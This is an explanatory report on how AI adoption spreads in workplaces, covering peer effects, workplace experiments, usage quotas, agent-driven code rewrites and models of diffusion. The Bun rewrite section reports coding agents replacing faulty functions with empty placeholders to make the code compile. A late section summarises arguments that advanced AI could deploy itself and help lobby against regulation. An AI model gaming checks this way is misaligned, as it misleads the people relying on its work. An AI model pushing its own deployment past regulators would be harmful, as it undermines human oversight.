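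The statistical model works week by week. It takes the engineers who have not yet opened Copilot CLI and estimates each one's chance of opening it that week. After first use, an engineer drops out of this part of the data. The model allows for job level, years at the company, how much code the person had been submitting and how often they had used Copilot in their editor. It also allows for differences between calendar weeks and between broad divisions. What remains is the link with colleagues' use over the previous 14 days, which the researchers measured in three ways:

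- the share of the person's code reviewers who had used Copilot CLI, counting engineers with whom the person had exchanged at least three reviews in the months before January
- the share of engineers under the same senior manager (their manager's manager) who had used it
- whether the person's direct manager had used it.

The researchers counted new users as staying if they used the tool on at least five of their first 14 days. For each measure, the table shows how much higher or lower engineers' odds of starting and staying were than those of engineers with a value of zero.

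| Compared with engineers at zero | Odds of starting | Odds of staying |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter or more of code reviewers used it | +54% | Similar rise |
| More than a quarter of engineers under the same senior manager used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| Had used Copilot in the editor on 60 or more days | +83% | Between −12% and −15% |
| Had submitted two or more code changes a week | +34% | +31% |

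A 216 percent rise in the odds can still leave an engineer with a low chance of starting. If an engineer with no users among these colleagues has a 2 percent chance of starting in any given week, the odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Raising them by 216 percent multiplies them by 3.16, which gives 0.0645. Dividing 0.0645 by 1.0645 (one plus the odds) converts them back to a chance of 6.1 percent. The same calculation gives 3.0 percent for code reviewers and 3.6 percent for a manager.

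Small weekly differences add up, however. At 2 percent a week, 28 percent of engineers would start within 16 weeks, and at 6.1 percent a week, 63 percent would. If colleagues caused the whole difference, they would greatly affect how fast the tool spread.

The trade publication LeadDev summarized the study as showing that first use is social, while continued use depends on how well the tool fits a person's work. The study's figures only partly support this. Two of the three measures of colleagues' use were linked less strongly to continued use than to first use. But having many users under the same senior manager was associated with a larger difference in continued use than writing a lot of code was.

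### What else could produce the pattern

The strongest link was with colleagues under the same senior manager, the group whose work an engineer is least likely to see. That group may include dozens of people the engineer hardly knows, whereas code reviewers see each other's work regularly. If engineers learned mainly by watching, reviewers should probably have mattered more. The comparison isn't decisive, because some people belong to both groups and a share based on a handful of reviewers is a rough measure. But people under the same senior manager also share products, deadlines and a boss who can tell them all to try something.

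A senior manager with 60 engineers might hold a demonstration in early March and ask everyone to try the tool. Twenty might do so that week, and twenty more after meeting a deadline. In the data, the second twenty start when a third of their peers are already users, although they are only doing what their boss asked. The model adjusts for weeks when engineers across the company were keener and for divisions that were keener throughout, but not for one manager's push in one month.

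Shared projects could have the same effect. A team that begins rewriting old software may have new work that suits an AI agent, leading several members to start using one within days of each other. Engineers with suitable work may have needed little persuasion, because the benefits were probably large. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that engineers who took up Copilot CLI or Claude Code completed about 24 percent more code changes than they otherwise would have, with no clear sign of fading over four months. However, completed changes are an imperfect measure of output, and the early users had chosen to start.

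Homophily may also play a part, and engineers' earlier use of Copilot captures only some of any shared taste for new tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say that they cannot separate influence between colleagues from homophily, and that a manager's use may come with an instruction. They also advise employers to make AI use visible, which goes beyond what they measured, because their logs record only that a colleague ran the tool, not whether anyone saw or heard about it.

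LeadDev went further, concluding that AI "spreads through peers, not mandates". The study did not measure mandates, so it cannot show that peers matter more.

Other evidence suggests that direction from management matters. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used repeated Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees. Those who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after allowing for personal characteristics and other aspects of the workplace. Like the figure for employer encouragement, this difference does not show cause and effect.

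Makridis also found that employees were more likely to see a clear strategy if they got useful feedback at work. He suggests that they infer the strategy from how managers behave rather than from formal policies. If so, it is hard to tell whether employees are learning from a manager or obeying one. A claims handler who sees the head of claims using an assistant learns both that the tool works and that the boss would probably like others to use it.

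### Starting without a colleague to copy

Many workers will try an AI tool even when none of their close colleagues have it. In a field experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, a randomly chosen group got access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside the email, meeting and writing software they already used. Most of the workers with access had no close colleague who also had it. Even so, more than 90 percent tried it, and weekly use settled at just under 40 percent.

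This is strong evidence that workers do not need a colleague's example to try AI. Copilot was a button in a program that workers had open all day, so trying it was much easier than planting a trial acre of hybrid corn. The figure could be higher than in an ordinary rollout, because workers may have felt chosen or expected somebody to check whether they used it.

Colleagues may matter more in turning trial into weekly use. About 80 percent of the workers with access used the tool at some point in the second half of the six-month experiment, but in a typical week most of them did not. The tool may have suited only occasional tasks, or workers may have had nobody to show them what else it could do. The usage rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

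There was also little sign that work changed beyond each person's own routine. Those who used Copilot in the second half of the experiment spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or kind of tasks people had.

Using American job advertisements, Schubert (2026) found in *Organizational Technology Ladders* that AI spread faster where more jobs were remote. If people learned about AI mainly by watching colleagues in person, remote work should have slowed its spread. When a firm's share of remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 was 10 percentage points higher, the share of its advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 was about 0.4 points higher. Between occupations in the same firm, the difference was 0.7 points.

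Firms that like new technology might choose both remote work and AI, so Schubert looked at firms that were under pressure to offer remote work because their competitors for workers were likely to offer it. This makes it more plausible that remote work caused firms to adopt AI. He argues that remote work led firms to invest in digital systems and to hire technical and managerial staff, who made AI easier to introduce.

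The result is some evidence against the theory that workers learn to use AI by watching colleagues, but it does not rule out other ways of learning from them. Job advertisements show what firms ask of recruits, not how many existing staff use AI. Remote workers can also still learn from each other through chat channels, screen sharing and code reviews. And investment in digital systems could easily raise AI use by more than the loss of some in-person conversations lowers it.

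### What colleagues tell each other

Contact with users can also put people off. Rowe, Suire and colleagues surveyed 1,665 employees of a large technology firm for *Beliefs, Controversies, and Innovation Diffusion*. They found both "spreaders", who often argued that everyone should use generative AI, and sceptical "inhibitors". Spreaders were more common among the strongest early adopters. Inhibitors were more common among people the study classed as "pure experimenters", so some of the sceptics had tried the tools themselves. Both groups worked in the same professions, so an employee could easily hear from both.

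In the insurance office, one neighbour might tell a claims handler that the assistant saves an hour a day, while another complains that it invented a clause. The handler learns from both, but only the first conversation is likely to speed up adoption. The Microsoft study would count both neighbours as users, even if one had tried the tool once that week and hated it. Its estimates therefore average the effects of recommendations and warnings, so a colleague's honest praise could have a larger effect than they suggest.

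AI may also change how often colleagues talk. If people ask a chatbot instead of each other, they may have fewer chances to learn how others use AI. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 office workers to imagine doing various tasks with and without AI, and to rate how likely they would be to seek help from a colleague. On a five-point scale, AI lowered the rating by 0.24 points on average and by 0.41 points for brainstorming. One participant wrote that they would still value a colleague's help but would need it less.

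A randomised experiment points the other way. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Randomly chosen employees got an AI assistant that could draw on the firm's own knowledge, while the rest worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had more connections to colleagues and exchanged knowledge with them more often. Specialists became more sought after as sources of knowledge than generalists did, while generalists had a larger increase in completed projects.

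The experiment deserves more weight because it followed people through three months of real work, whereas Chow and colleagues recorded intentions about imaginary tasks. Both results could still be right, since a specialist with a good AI assistant may ask colleagues fewer questions but have more time and more to offer when they ask for help. The experiment measured knowledge exchange in general, so it does not show whether the extra conversations led anyone else to take up AI.

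### The fear of looking lazy

Colleagues can pass on what they know about AI only if they admit to using it, and several experiments suggest they have reason not to. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did see AI users that way. A poster on the same research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got other help or none. It also reports that in a hiring task with money at stake, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

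According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, people judged AI users more harshly than those who had asked a colleague for help, so needing help does not fully explain why AI users are judged badly.

Programmers can also be penalized for using AI. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed engineers the same piece of code with different accounts of how its author had written it. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

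Participants in these experiments judged people they did not know. A manager who has worked with Maria for ten years has better evidence of her ability than the fact that she uses an AI assistant. Attitudes may also have softened since 2025, as daily use has become more common. The hiring result suggests that the penalty should shrink as more evaluators use AI themselves.

Fear of the penalty can change what people do even when the change costs them money. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations. They first chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could switch to it. A specialist would evaluate their work and help decide who got a further, better-paid job. Some workers, chosen at random, knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched.

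When the evaluator could see their reliance on AI, workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2 percent of cases instead of 30.5 percent, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. This happened even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge how accurate they would be in the same job, again with AI. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong track record made no difference. They seem to have worried that relying on AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

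The workers were right to worry. When Almog later asked some of them to rate each other, they penalized three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. A worker who corrected one mistake by following the AI three more times would therefore have received a slightly lower rating.

### Hidden use

People who fear such judgements can hide their use of AI. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people in jobs such as law, data science and human resources who used generative AI at least weekly. They benefited when colleagues shared what they knew, but they also took pride in removing every sign of AI from their own work, because this seemed to prove that they knew their field well enough to correct the AI's output. Xia and colleagues conclude that hiding AI use leaves fewer chances to learn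 from others.

Xia and colleagues held nineteen interviews in the winter of 2024 to 2025, too few to show how common such pride is, but the interviews do reveal a motive for hiding AI use other than shame. They also cite a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey in which 53 percent of employees did not tell their employer about their use.

When workers hide their AI use, they may slow the spread of warnings about the tools more than the spread of the tools themselves. If Maria hides her use of an AI assistant, the man at the next desk sees only that she writes good letters quickly. He may find a chatbot on his own, as many workers have, but he won't hear from her that it gets policy dates wrong.

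An obvious remedy is to let colleagues see each other's AI use. Chow and colleagues found that people's intention to ask for help was about 0.3 points higher when they imagined using AI in a workspace visible to colleagues than when they imagined using it privately. Participants explained that colleagues would already know the background and could see that they had made an effort. In Almog's experiment, by contrast, visibility discouraged people from using AI. The results probably differ because of who was looking. People may learn more in a workspace shared with colleagues but hide their AI use when the record goes to whoever decides on the next contract.

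### Use for show

Some employers now pressure staff to use AI, which can lead workers to exaggerate their use rather than hide it. A large Chinese medical-device company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and research staff in March 2025. Only 14.8 percent tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2 percent of average monthly pay for repeated failures. Gong, Hou and colleagues analysed the text of every query in *When Less Is More* (2026).

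The rule brought in many new users. Another 31.2 percent of staff tried the assistant for the first time in April and 9.1 percent in May. But 12 percent of those who used it in a month sent exactly 200 queries, and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Users sent many of their queries in a rush towards the end of the month. About 31 percent of the queries repeated an earlier one word for word or had nothing to do with work.

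In July the company halved the target to 100. Because headquarters sent only a memo, some branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. This let Gong and colleagues compare branches under the old and new targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per person a month, or about 30 percent, and about 90 percent of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. The number of useful queries barely changed. Sales staff sold about 7 percent more per month, perhaps because they had been spending selling time on pointless queries.

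The estimate is fairly credible because sales in the two groups had followed similar paths before the switch, although branches did not switch at random. When the target fell, even employees who had used the assistant before any target existed made fewer pointless queries. The old target had led some willing users to make extra queries just to raise their counts.

Colleagues, like managers, can create this pressure. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that a Meta employee built a dashboard on which coworkers could compete to use the most AI. The top person averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost the company more than $1.4 million. Some of that may have been useful work, but employees can also rise in a ranking by volume through wasteful use.

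When workers use AI for show, it is harder to tell whether they took it up because their colleagues did. Queries or active days can rise across a team because its members are all trying to meet the same target. A worker who watches a colleague type filler into a chatbot learns that the company counts queries, but nothing about what the tool is good for.

### Evidence that would settle the cause

The best test would be to decide by lottery who in each team gets a tool first. An insurer with 90 teams of ten claims handlers could, for three months, give an AI assistant to nobody in 30 teams, to two random members of each team in another 30, and to five in each of the last 30. Everyone else would get access in the fourth month. Random assignment would spread keen experimenters, suitable work and pushy managers about evenly across the three groups. If handlers who get access in the fourth month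 start using the assistant sooner where more teammates already use it, those teammates are very probably the reason.

The comparison between two and five early users would also show whether a single informed contact is enough. To find out what colleagues contribute, the insurer could have the early users in some teams demonstrate the assistant once a week, while those in other teams just do their usual work. In some teams the manager could be among the first users, which would help to separate the effect of a boss's example from that of a peer's. Researchers should judge the results by sampling finished work, since handlers who know their queries are being counted may send unnecessary ones.

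Existing experiments come close to answering this question but do not quite test it. The Copilot experiment chose individuals at random, but most had no close colleague with access, so it offers few cases of users working side by side. The World Bank experiment measured what colleagues knew about a ChatGPT study, not whether they used ChatGPT. Castro's *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations* describes a trial at a bank in Uganda that gives an AI tool to some branches and not others. The trial should show how AI changes the help staff seek from colleagues and supervisors, but a comparison of whole branches cannot easily show whether one employee took up the tool because of another.

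A lottery would have practical problems too. Handlers without the assistant could use a free chatbot, and those who eat lunch with teams that have the assistant would pick up tips. Both would make the difference between teams look smaller than it is. But many employers already introduce AI tools in stages because licences are expensive, and drawing the order by lot would add little cost.

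## Can AI spread through a workplace without people learning from one another?

AI can spread through a workplace even if colleagues never discuss it. An Iowa farmer could learn about hybrid corn from a neighbour, a salesman or a trial acre. A claims handler can also learn to use an AI assistant by asking it, get one in an update to existing software, or lose a task to an AI agent that only one person in the company knows how to run. So far, these additional routes have worked well for getting people started and for changing work that a computer can check, but less well elsewhere.

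### AI compared with seed and machines

People depend less on each other's experience when they can easily find things out for themselves. The table compares four technologies on the features that affect this.

| | Hybrid corn | Diesel locomotive | Chat assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to see a result | One harvest a year | Months of running | Seconds for style, months for some errors | Minutes to days, longer for hidden errors |
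| Cost of a trial | An acre for a season | The price of a locomotive | A few minutes | Fees, and time to connect it to the firm's systems |
| Can others see it in use? | Yes, from the next field | Yes | Only if the user shows them | Often only the finished work |
| Does one user's lesson fit another? | Mostly, on similar land | Mostly, on similar routes | For similar tasks | For similar tasks and systems |
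| How fast the product changes | Over years | Over years | Every few months | Every few months |

Fast results matter most because they let people learn quickly from their own trials. In the earlier fertiliser example, a farmer who had watched a neighbour for two seasons could expect to earn 52 per acre in the first season instead of 28. If the same formula and numbers apply to a claims handler, with each letter counted as a trial, the loss from not knowing how best to use the assistant is 36 / (1 + n) after n letters. Twenty letters, perhaps a morning's work, reduce the loss from 36 to 1.71. Learning from two of a colleague's letters as well would reduce it to 1.57, a gain of about 0.15, compared with the farmer's gain of 24.

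This applies only to results the handler can see. When mistakes surface months later, hearing from a colleague who has already had a complaint can save the handler as much trouble as seeing a neighbour's harvest saved a farmer.

What colleagues teach one another also goes out of date when the product changes often. Someone who found that the assistant could not read scanned forms may still discourage others from using it after an update has fixed the problem.

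Cheap, instant access to AI removes a delay that once gave people time to learn. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recall that many people in the 1990s waited years until they could afford a computer, and in the meantime practised using the internet at work or at a friend's house. New AI features, by contrast, reach everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still take a long time to change how they work. They argue that it feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use the latest feature.

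### Asking the tool

A chatbot can explain what it does, suggest ways to use it in claims work and improve a handler's first attempt. This may be one reason more than 90 percent of workers in the Copilot experiment tried the tool, even though most had no close colleague with access.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the example of doctors who type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what they have missed. Older hospital software required long meetings, IT experts and training sessions before anyone could use it. These doctors started using chatbots mostly without involving their hospitals.

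But users have to know there is something to ask about. ChatGPT's "thinking" models reason at length before answering. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI added them, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Anyone could have asked ChatGPT which model suited a hard problem, but few people seem to have done so.

An assistant also lacks much of what colleagues know. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that organisations never write down much of their knowledge (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts). An assistant cannot tell a new handler that one supervisor sends back every refusal letter that lacks a phone number, unless somebody has written this down. It also judges its own mistakes poorly, so handlers still need each other's warnings.

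### Updates and orders

OpenAI solved the problem of neglected thinking models by changing the product. GPT-5 came with a switcher that chooses a model automatically, so users did not have to learn anything from colleagues or anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically.

A software update can spread AI without people learning from one another only if they already use the software and the new feature requires no decision from them. A button that drafts replies, for example, does nothing until someone presses it. Updates can also leave users worse informed, because those who don't know that the assistant has changed will keep checking for the old version's mistakes.

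AI can spread without people learning from one another if managers order staff to use it. At the Chinese medical-device company with the query quota, though, the order got staff to try AI much faster than it got them to do useful work with it.

An order to use AI is more effective when it changes the process than when it asks each person to change a habit. If the head of claims at an insurer sends every new claim through an AI agent first, all the claims handlers are working with AI the next morning. They may still need months to learn which of the agent's conclusions to distrust.

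### Agents that fit themselves in

Fitting AI into a company's systems still takes skilled people, such as the engineers whom AI vendors send to their clients. OpenAI's engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a sign that AI companies accept the need for such work. These engineers are in limited supply, as are Malawi's agricultural advisers. If AI agents could do the same work, the shortage would matter much less.

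Agents already do some setup and maintenance work inside software companies. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a team that started a product with no existing code and had the coding agent Codex set up the project. Codex also wrote the first version of the file that tells agents how to work there. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes Honk, a Spotify agent that carries out changes across thousands of code repositories. Uber used agents in a system that removed more than a million lines of obsolete code, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026).

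People still limit the pace in these cases. At Uber, the team that owns the code reviews each proposed change. Spotify had to deal with a backlog of automated changes and pushed its teams to standardise their code. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* warns customers that agents can finish in months but "change management still sets the pace". Anthropic sells such agents and would gain from a more optimistic message, so the warning deserves some weight.

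Old systems are harder for agents to fit into. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) explains that important knowledge about long-lived software sits outside the code, including makeshift fixes and other teams' expectations. Somebody has to learn these constraints before changing anything. An agent can read every file in the insurance office's claims system and still not know that the finance department relies on a report that runs every Friday.

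### Half a million lines in eleven days

A company can also get more from AI without many people adopting it, if a few employees use agents to do the work of a large team. This happened in 2026 in several software rewrites, which moved programs from one programming language to another. Companies used to avoid big rewrites because they tied up a team for a year or more and gave customers little new.

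Bun, a tool for running and testing JavaScript programs, was crashing and leaking memory too often. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using Anthropic's Claude to move Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust, which catches many of the mistakes that cause these problems before a program runs. The move took 11 days in May.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and turned the result into a written guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Nothing worked at first, and the agents spent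 most of the remaining time clearing about 16,000 errors and getting Bun's existing tests to pass.

Sumner also had to notice the agents' mistakes. Within two minutes of the full run starting, they were interfering with one another's files. Later, when he told them to make the code compile, or turn into a program the computer can run, some replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. Both times he changed the written instructions, and the agents stopped. Only one person had to learn each lesson, because every agent then worked from the new instructions. Among 64 programmers, each lesson would have had to pass from person to person, and some might have missed it.

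Most users received the rewritten Bun through an update. Anthropic, which owns Bun, put the new version into its coding tool Claude Code on 17 June. Startup became 10 percent faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed", Sumner writes. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which convinced him that it was running the new code. Claude Code's users were already using AI, but they had not decided to rely on half a million lines of code that AI had translated.

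GitHub, the Microsoft company that makes Copilot, rebuilt the software that runs Copilot's agents more gradually. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, for about $120,000 in AI fees and three weeks of one engineer's time. That engineer, Stephen Toub, replaced one component at a time while GitHub kept releasing new versions. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub says a rewrite this size was not affordable before agents. He estimates that it would have taken a whole team a year or two (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

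GitHub's publicity credited the new software to "just one engineer and a team of agents", but Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's teammates connected it to other products and reviewed the work, though no human read all 800,000 lines. Copilot CLI, the agent that seemed to spread among Microsoft's engineers through colleagues and managers, runs on this software. Engineers may have learned from each other to open the tool, but they didn't need each other's help to get the new code it runs on.

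Surveys of how many people use AI would barely register a large increase in output from a few workers. Suppose five of a firm's 100 programmers hand most of their work to agents and each produce ten times as much code as before, while the other 95 work as usual. If each programmer originally produced one unit of code, the five now produce 50 units and the others 95, so 5 percent of the programmers produce about 34 percent of the code.

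Code is a poor measure of value, though. Sumner thinks the rewrites would have taken three engineers about a year, but he also says they would never have spent a year on that. Realistically, they would have kept fixing bugs one at a time.

Rewrites also suit agents unusually well, as Engineer's Codex points out, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's tests made more than a million separate checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could reuse them all. The tests still missed 19 known faults, which the team then fixed. A new product has no earlier program to check against, and people often discover what they want only by trying it.

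Microsoft has advertised a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing its older software. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise systems of several million lines within months. Bun's rewrite beat Microsoft's goal, at nearly 1.5 million lines a month, so the pace is clearly possible for some programs. But the warning still applies to old bank and government systems, which may have few tests and nobody left who remembers why they work as they do.

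Claims handling is more like the bank's system than like Bun. An insurer could test an agent on ten years of past claims, but some of those decisions were wrong, and two good handlers might decide the same claim differently. A few people with agents could settle many more claims, but they couldn't quickly tell how many they had settled badly.

### New firms instead of changed ones

AI can also spread through an industry without spreading through its existing firms. A new insurer could design its work around agents from the beginning, charge less and win customers from an old insurer whose handlers still write every letter themselves. Second Thoughts suggests that nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules could outcompete more cautious organisations.

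The closest thing to evidence is the OpenAI product that began with no code. Three engineers directing agents produced about a million lines in five months, without having to work around an old system. This shows that a small new team can build software quickly, but it doesn't show that the team can take customers from an established company. OpenAI also had experts in its own tool.

Even a successful new firm needs time to grow. If an AI-based insurer starts with 1 percent of the market and doubles its share every year, it will have 32 percent after five years and pass half in the sixth. It would also need a licence, money to pay claims and a reputation for paying them. Online businesses with few such requirements could grow much faster. A new firm may spread AI more by threatening older insurers than by taking their customers, because an insurer that sees a rival cutting prices has a strong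 reason to order its staff to use AI.

### The dispute over advanced AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if the technology advances quickly. In their account, companies must first turn new models into useful products, then people must learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws must change. Better AI does not automatically speed up the later steps. They point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

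Their best evidence on safety comes from software that predicts what individual people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. They found about 50 uses of such software, most of which relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution seems justified in these fields. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Medical device regulation and newer laws such as the European Union's AI Act enforce some of this caution.

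The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most careful users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. While hospitals debated sepsis tools, doctors started using chatbots on their own. The project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It adds that people use AI "often against company policy" because a tool this general needs no special installation.

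Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most tasks are mundane even in risky professions. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider asking for second opinions a sensible use, since even an unreliable tool can help a doctor spot mistakes.

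The figures for doctors conflict less than they seem to, because "clinical decisions" can cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment. Neither figure measures how often doctors followed bad advice. The lawyers' 60-point jump is more doubtful. American surveys that kept their wording the same found rises of only seven or eight points over about a year, so a change in the question or in who answered it may explain part of the jump.

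The two sides also disagree about whether hours of use matter. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project objects that a single session can be important. It cites the American tariffs of 2025, which resembled what chatbots recommended when asked how to set tariffs, although the government denied using AI. That case is unproven, but the objection is sound. The GitHub rewrite took about three weeks of Toub's time, so counting the hours people spend with AI would make it look minor.

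The AI Futures Project's forecast does not depend on most workplaces changing. The group is concerned mainly with AI companies, governments and the armed forces, and expects AI companies to use their models to build better ones. These companies have skilled staff and little regulation to slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system cannot remove legal and organisational limits by improving its own design. Both points can be true, since the limits on a hospital do not apply to an AI company's research team.

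Some writers go further and argue that sufficiently capable AI would deploy itself. They reason that experts can already overcome most obstacles to using AI but are scarce, and that AI as good as the best human consultants, engineers and salespeople would end that scarcity. It could learn a job by watching the staff, offer each employer a free month's trial and help its makers lobby against regulation. Companies that didn't adopt it would then lose business to those that did.

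This argument is strongest where the obstacle is a shortage of expert labour, as with connecting AI to old computer systems, and weaker where people disagree about what they want. A union that opposes an agent, or a regulator that wants a human to sign every refusal, can also use AI to argue for going slowly. Less capable agents will also arrive first, giving some employers and regulators experience with them before such a system exists. But slow uptake of those agents would not prove that uptake of later ones will be slow too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar point, accepting that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denying that this makes AI like past technologies.

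At present, the fast view fits work that one person can start without permission and check easily, such as drafting letters, writing code with good tests and much of the research inside AI companies. The slow view fits work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, or that can't change until several departments and a regulator agree. Many jobs include both kinds. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a puzzling rash tonight, but the hospital may spend years deciding whether to let software diagnose rashes by itself. In the insurance office, the way staff write letters could change within weeks, but the insurer is likely to take much longer to let an agent refuse claims, because a customer who is wrongly refused can sue.

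## What forecast does the diffusion evidence give for AI at work?

If AI keeps spreading among American firms at the pace of the year to October 2026, about half of them will use it by the end of 2028 and nine in ten by 2033. This forecast is based on a standard S-shaped curve fitted to Census Bureau figures, but other curves fit almost as well, including some on which adoption never reaches nine in ten. The forecast also counts every firm that uses AI for anything, whereas the need for oversight depends more on how much work AI does and how much of that work goes unchecked.

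### The logistic curve

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and t0 is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling. At first the share grows almost exponentially, by about 65 percent a year if r is 0.5. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described the spread of hybrid seed in each region with three such numbers: when it began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off.

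The natural logarithm of s/(K − s), the ratio of those who have adopted to those who still will, rises by r every year. This ratio is 1/9 when adoption is at 10 percent of the ceiling K and 9 when it is at 90 percent, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes 2 ln 9 / r years, or about 4.39/r.

The same rule gives a rough growth rate for any technology with two dated observations. The table assumes a ceiling of 100 percent for every technology. The corn land figures come from *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*. The student figures come from *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at a liberal arts college where use of AI for study rose from 9.4 to 82.7 percent in under two years.

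| What spread | Growth rate r, per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI among students at one college, 2022 to 2024 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Hybrid corn across Iowa's corn land, 1933 to 1943 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Hybrid corn among farmers in two Iowa communities, 1933 to 1936 | 0.60 | 7.4 |
| AI among US firms, November 2025 to October 2026 | 0.50 | 8.7 |
| Diesels within the average American railway | 0.49 | 9 |
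| Hybrid corn across all US corn land, 1933 to 1960 | 0.38 | 11.7 |

By this measure, AI is spreading among firms about as fast as diesel locomotives spread within railways, and a little more slowly than hybrid corn spread among Iowa's farmers. It spread about four times as fast among the students, who could open a chatbot without asking an IT department. The student figure relies on their memory of when they had started.

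Hybrid corn spread across Iowa's land almost three times as fast as it spread across the country's. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for other regions, so farmers there started later. When groups start at different times, overall adoption rises more slowly than adoption within any one group. American industries are also at different stages of adopting AI. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The national growth rate may therefore understate how fast AI spreads within an industry once firms there start using it.

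### The Bass model

The logistic curve does not distinguish between people who adopt because of an advertisement and people who adopt because of a colleague. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model that does:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. Outside influence, such as advertising or an order from management, makes a fraction p of the remaining people adopt each year. Influence from existing users adds a further fraction, qF, which rises in proportion to their number.

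Across many past products, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. Suppose these values apply to the forty claims handlers in the insurance office, all of whom will eventually use an assistant. At the start there are no users to learn from, so handlers adopt at a rate of 1.2 a year (0.03 × 40). Once twenty have adopted, the other twenty adopt at a rate of 4.4 a year, with 0.6 due to outside influence and 3.8 due to colleagues.

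Adoption is fastest after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or 6.2 years here, when 46 percent of the handlers have adopted. Colleagues account for about four fifths of all adoptions. But if managers tripled outside influence to 0.09, half the handlers would adopt within 3.9 years instead of 6.6, although colleagues would still account for about three fifths of adoptions.

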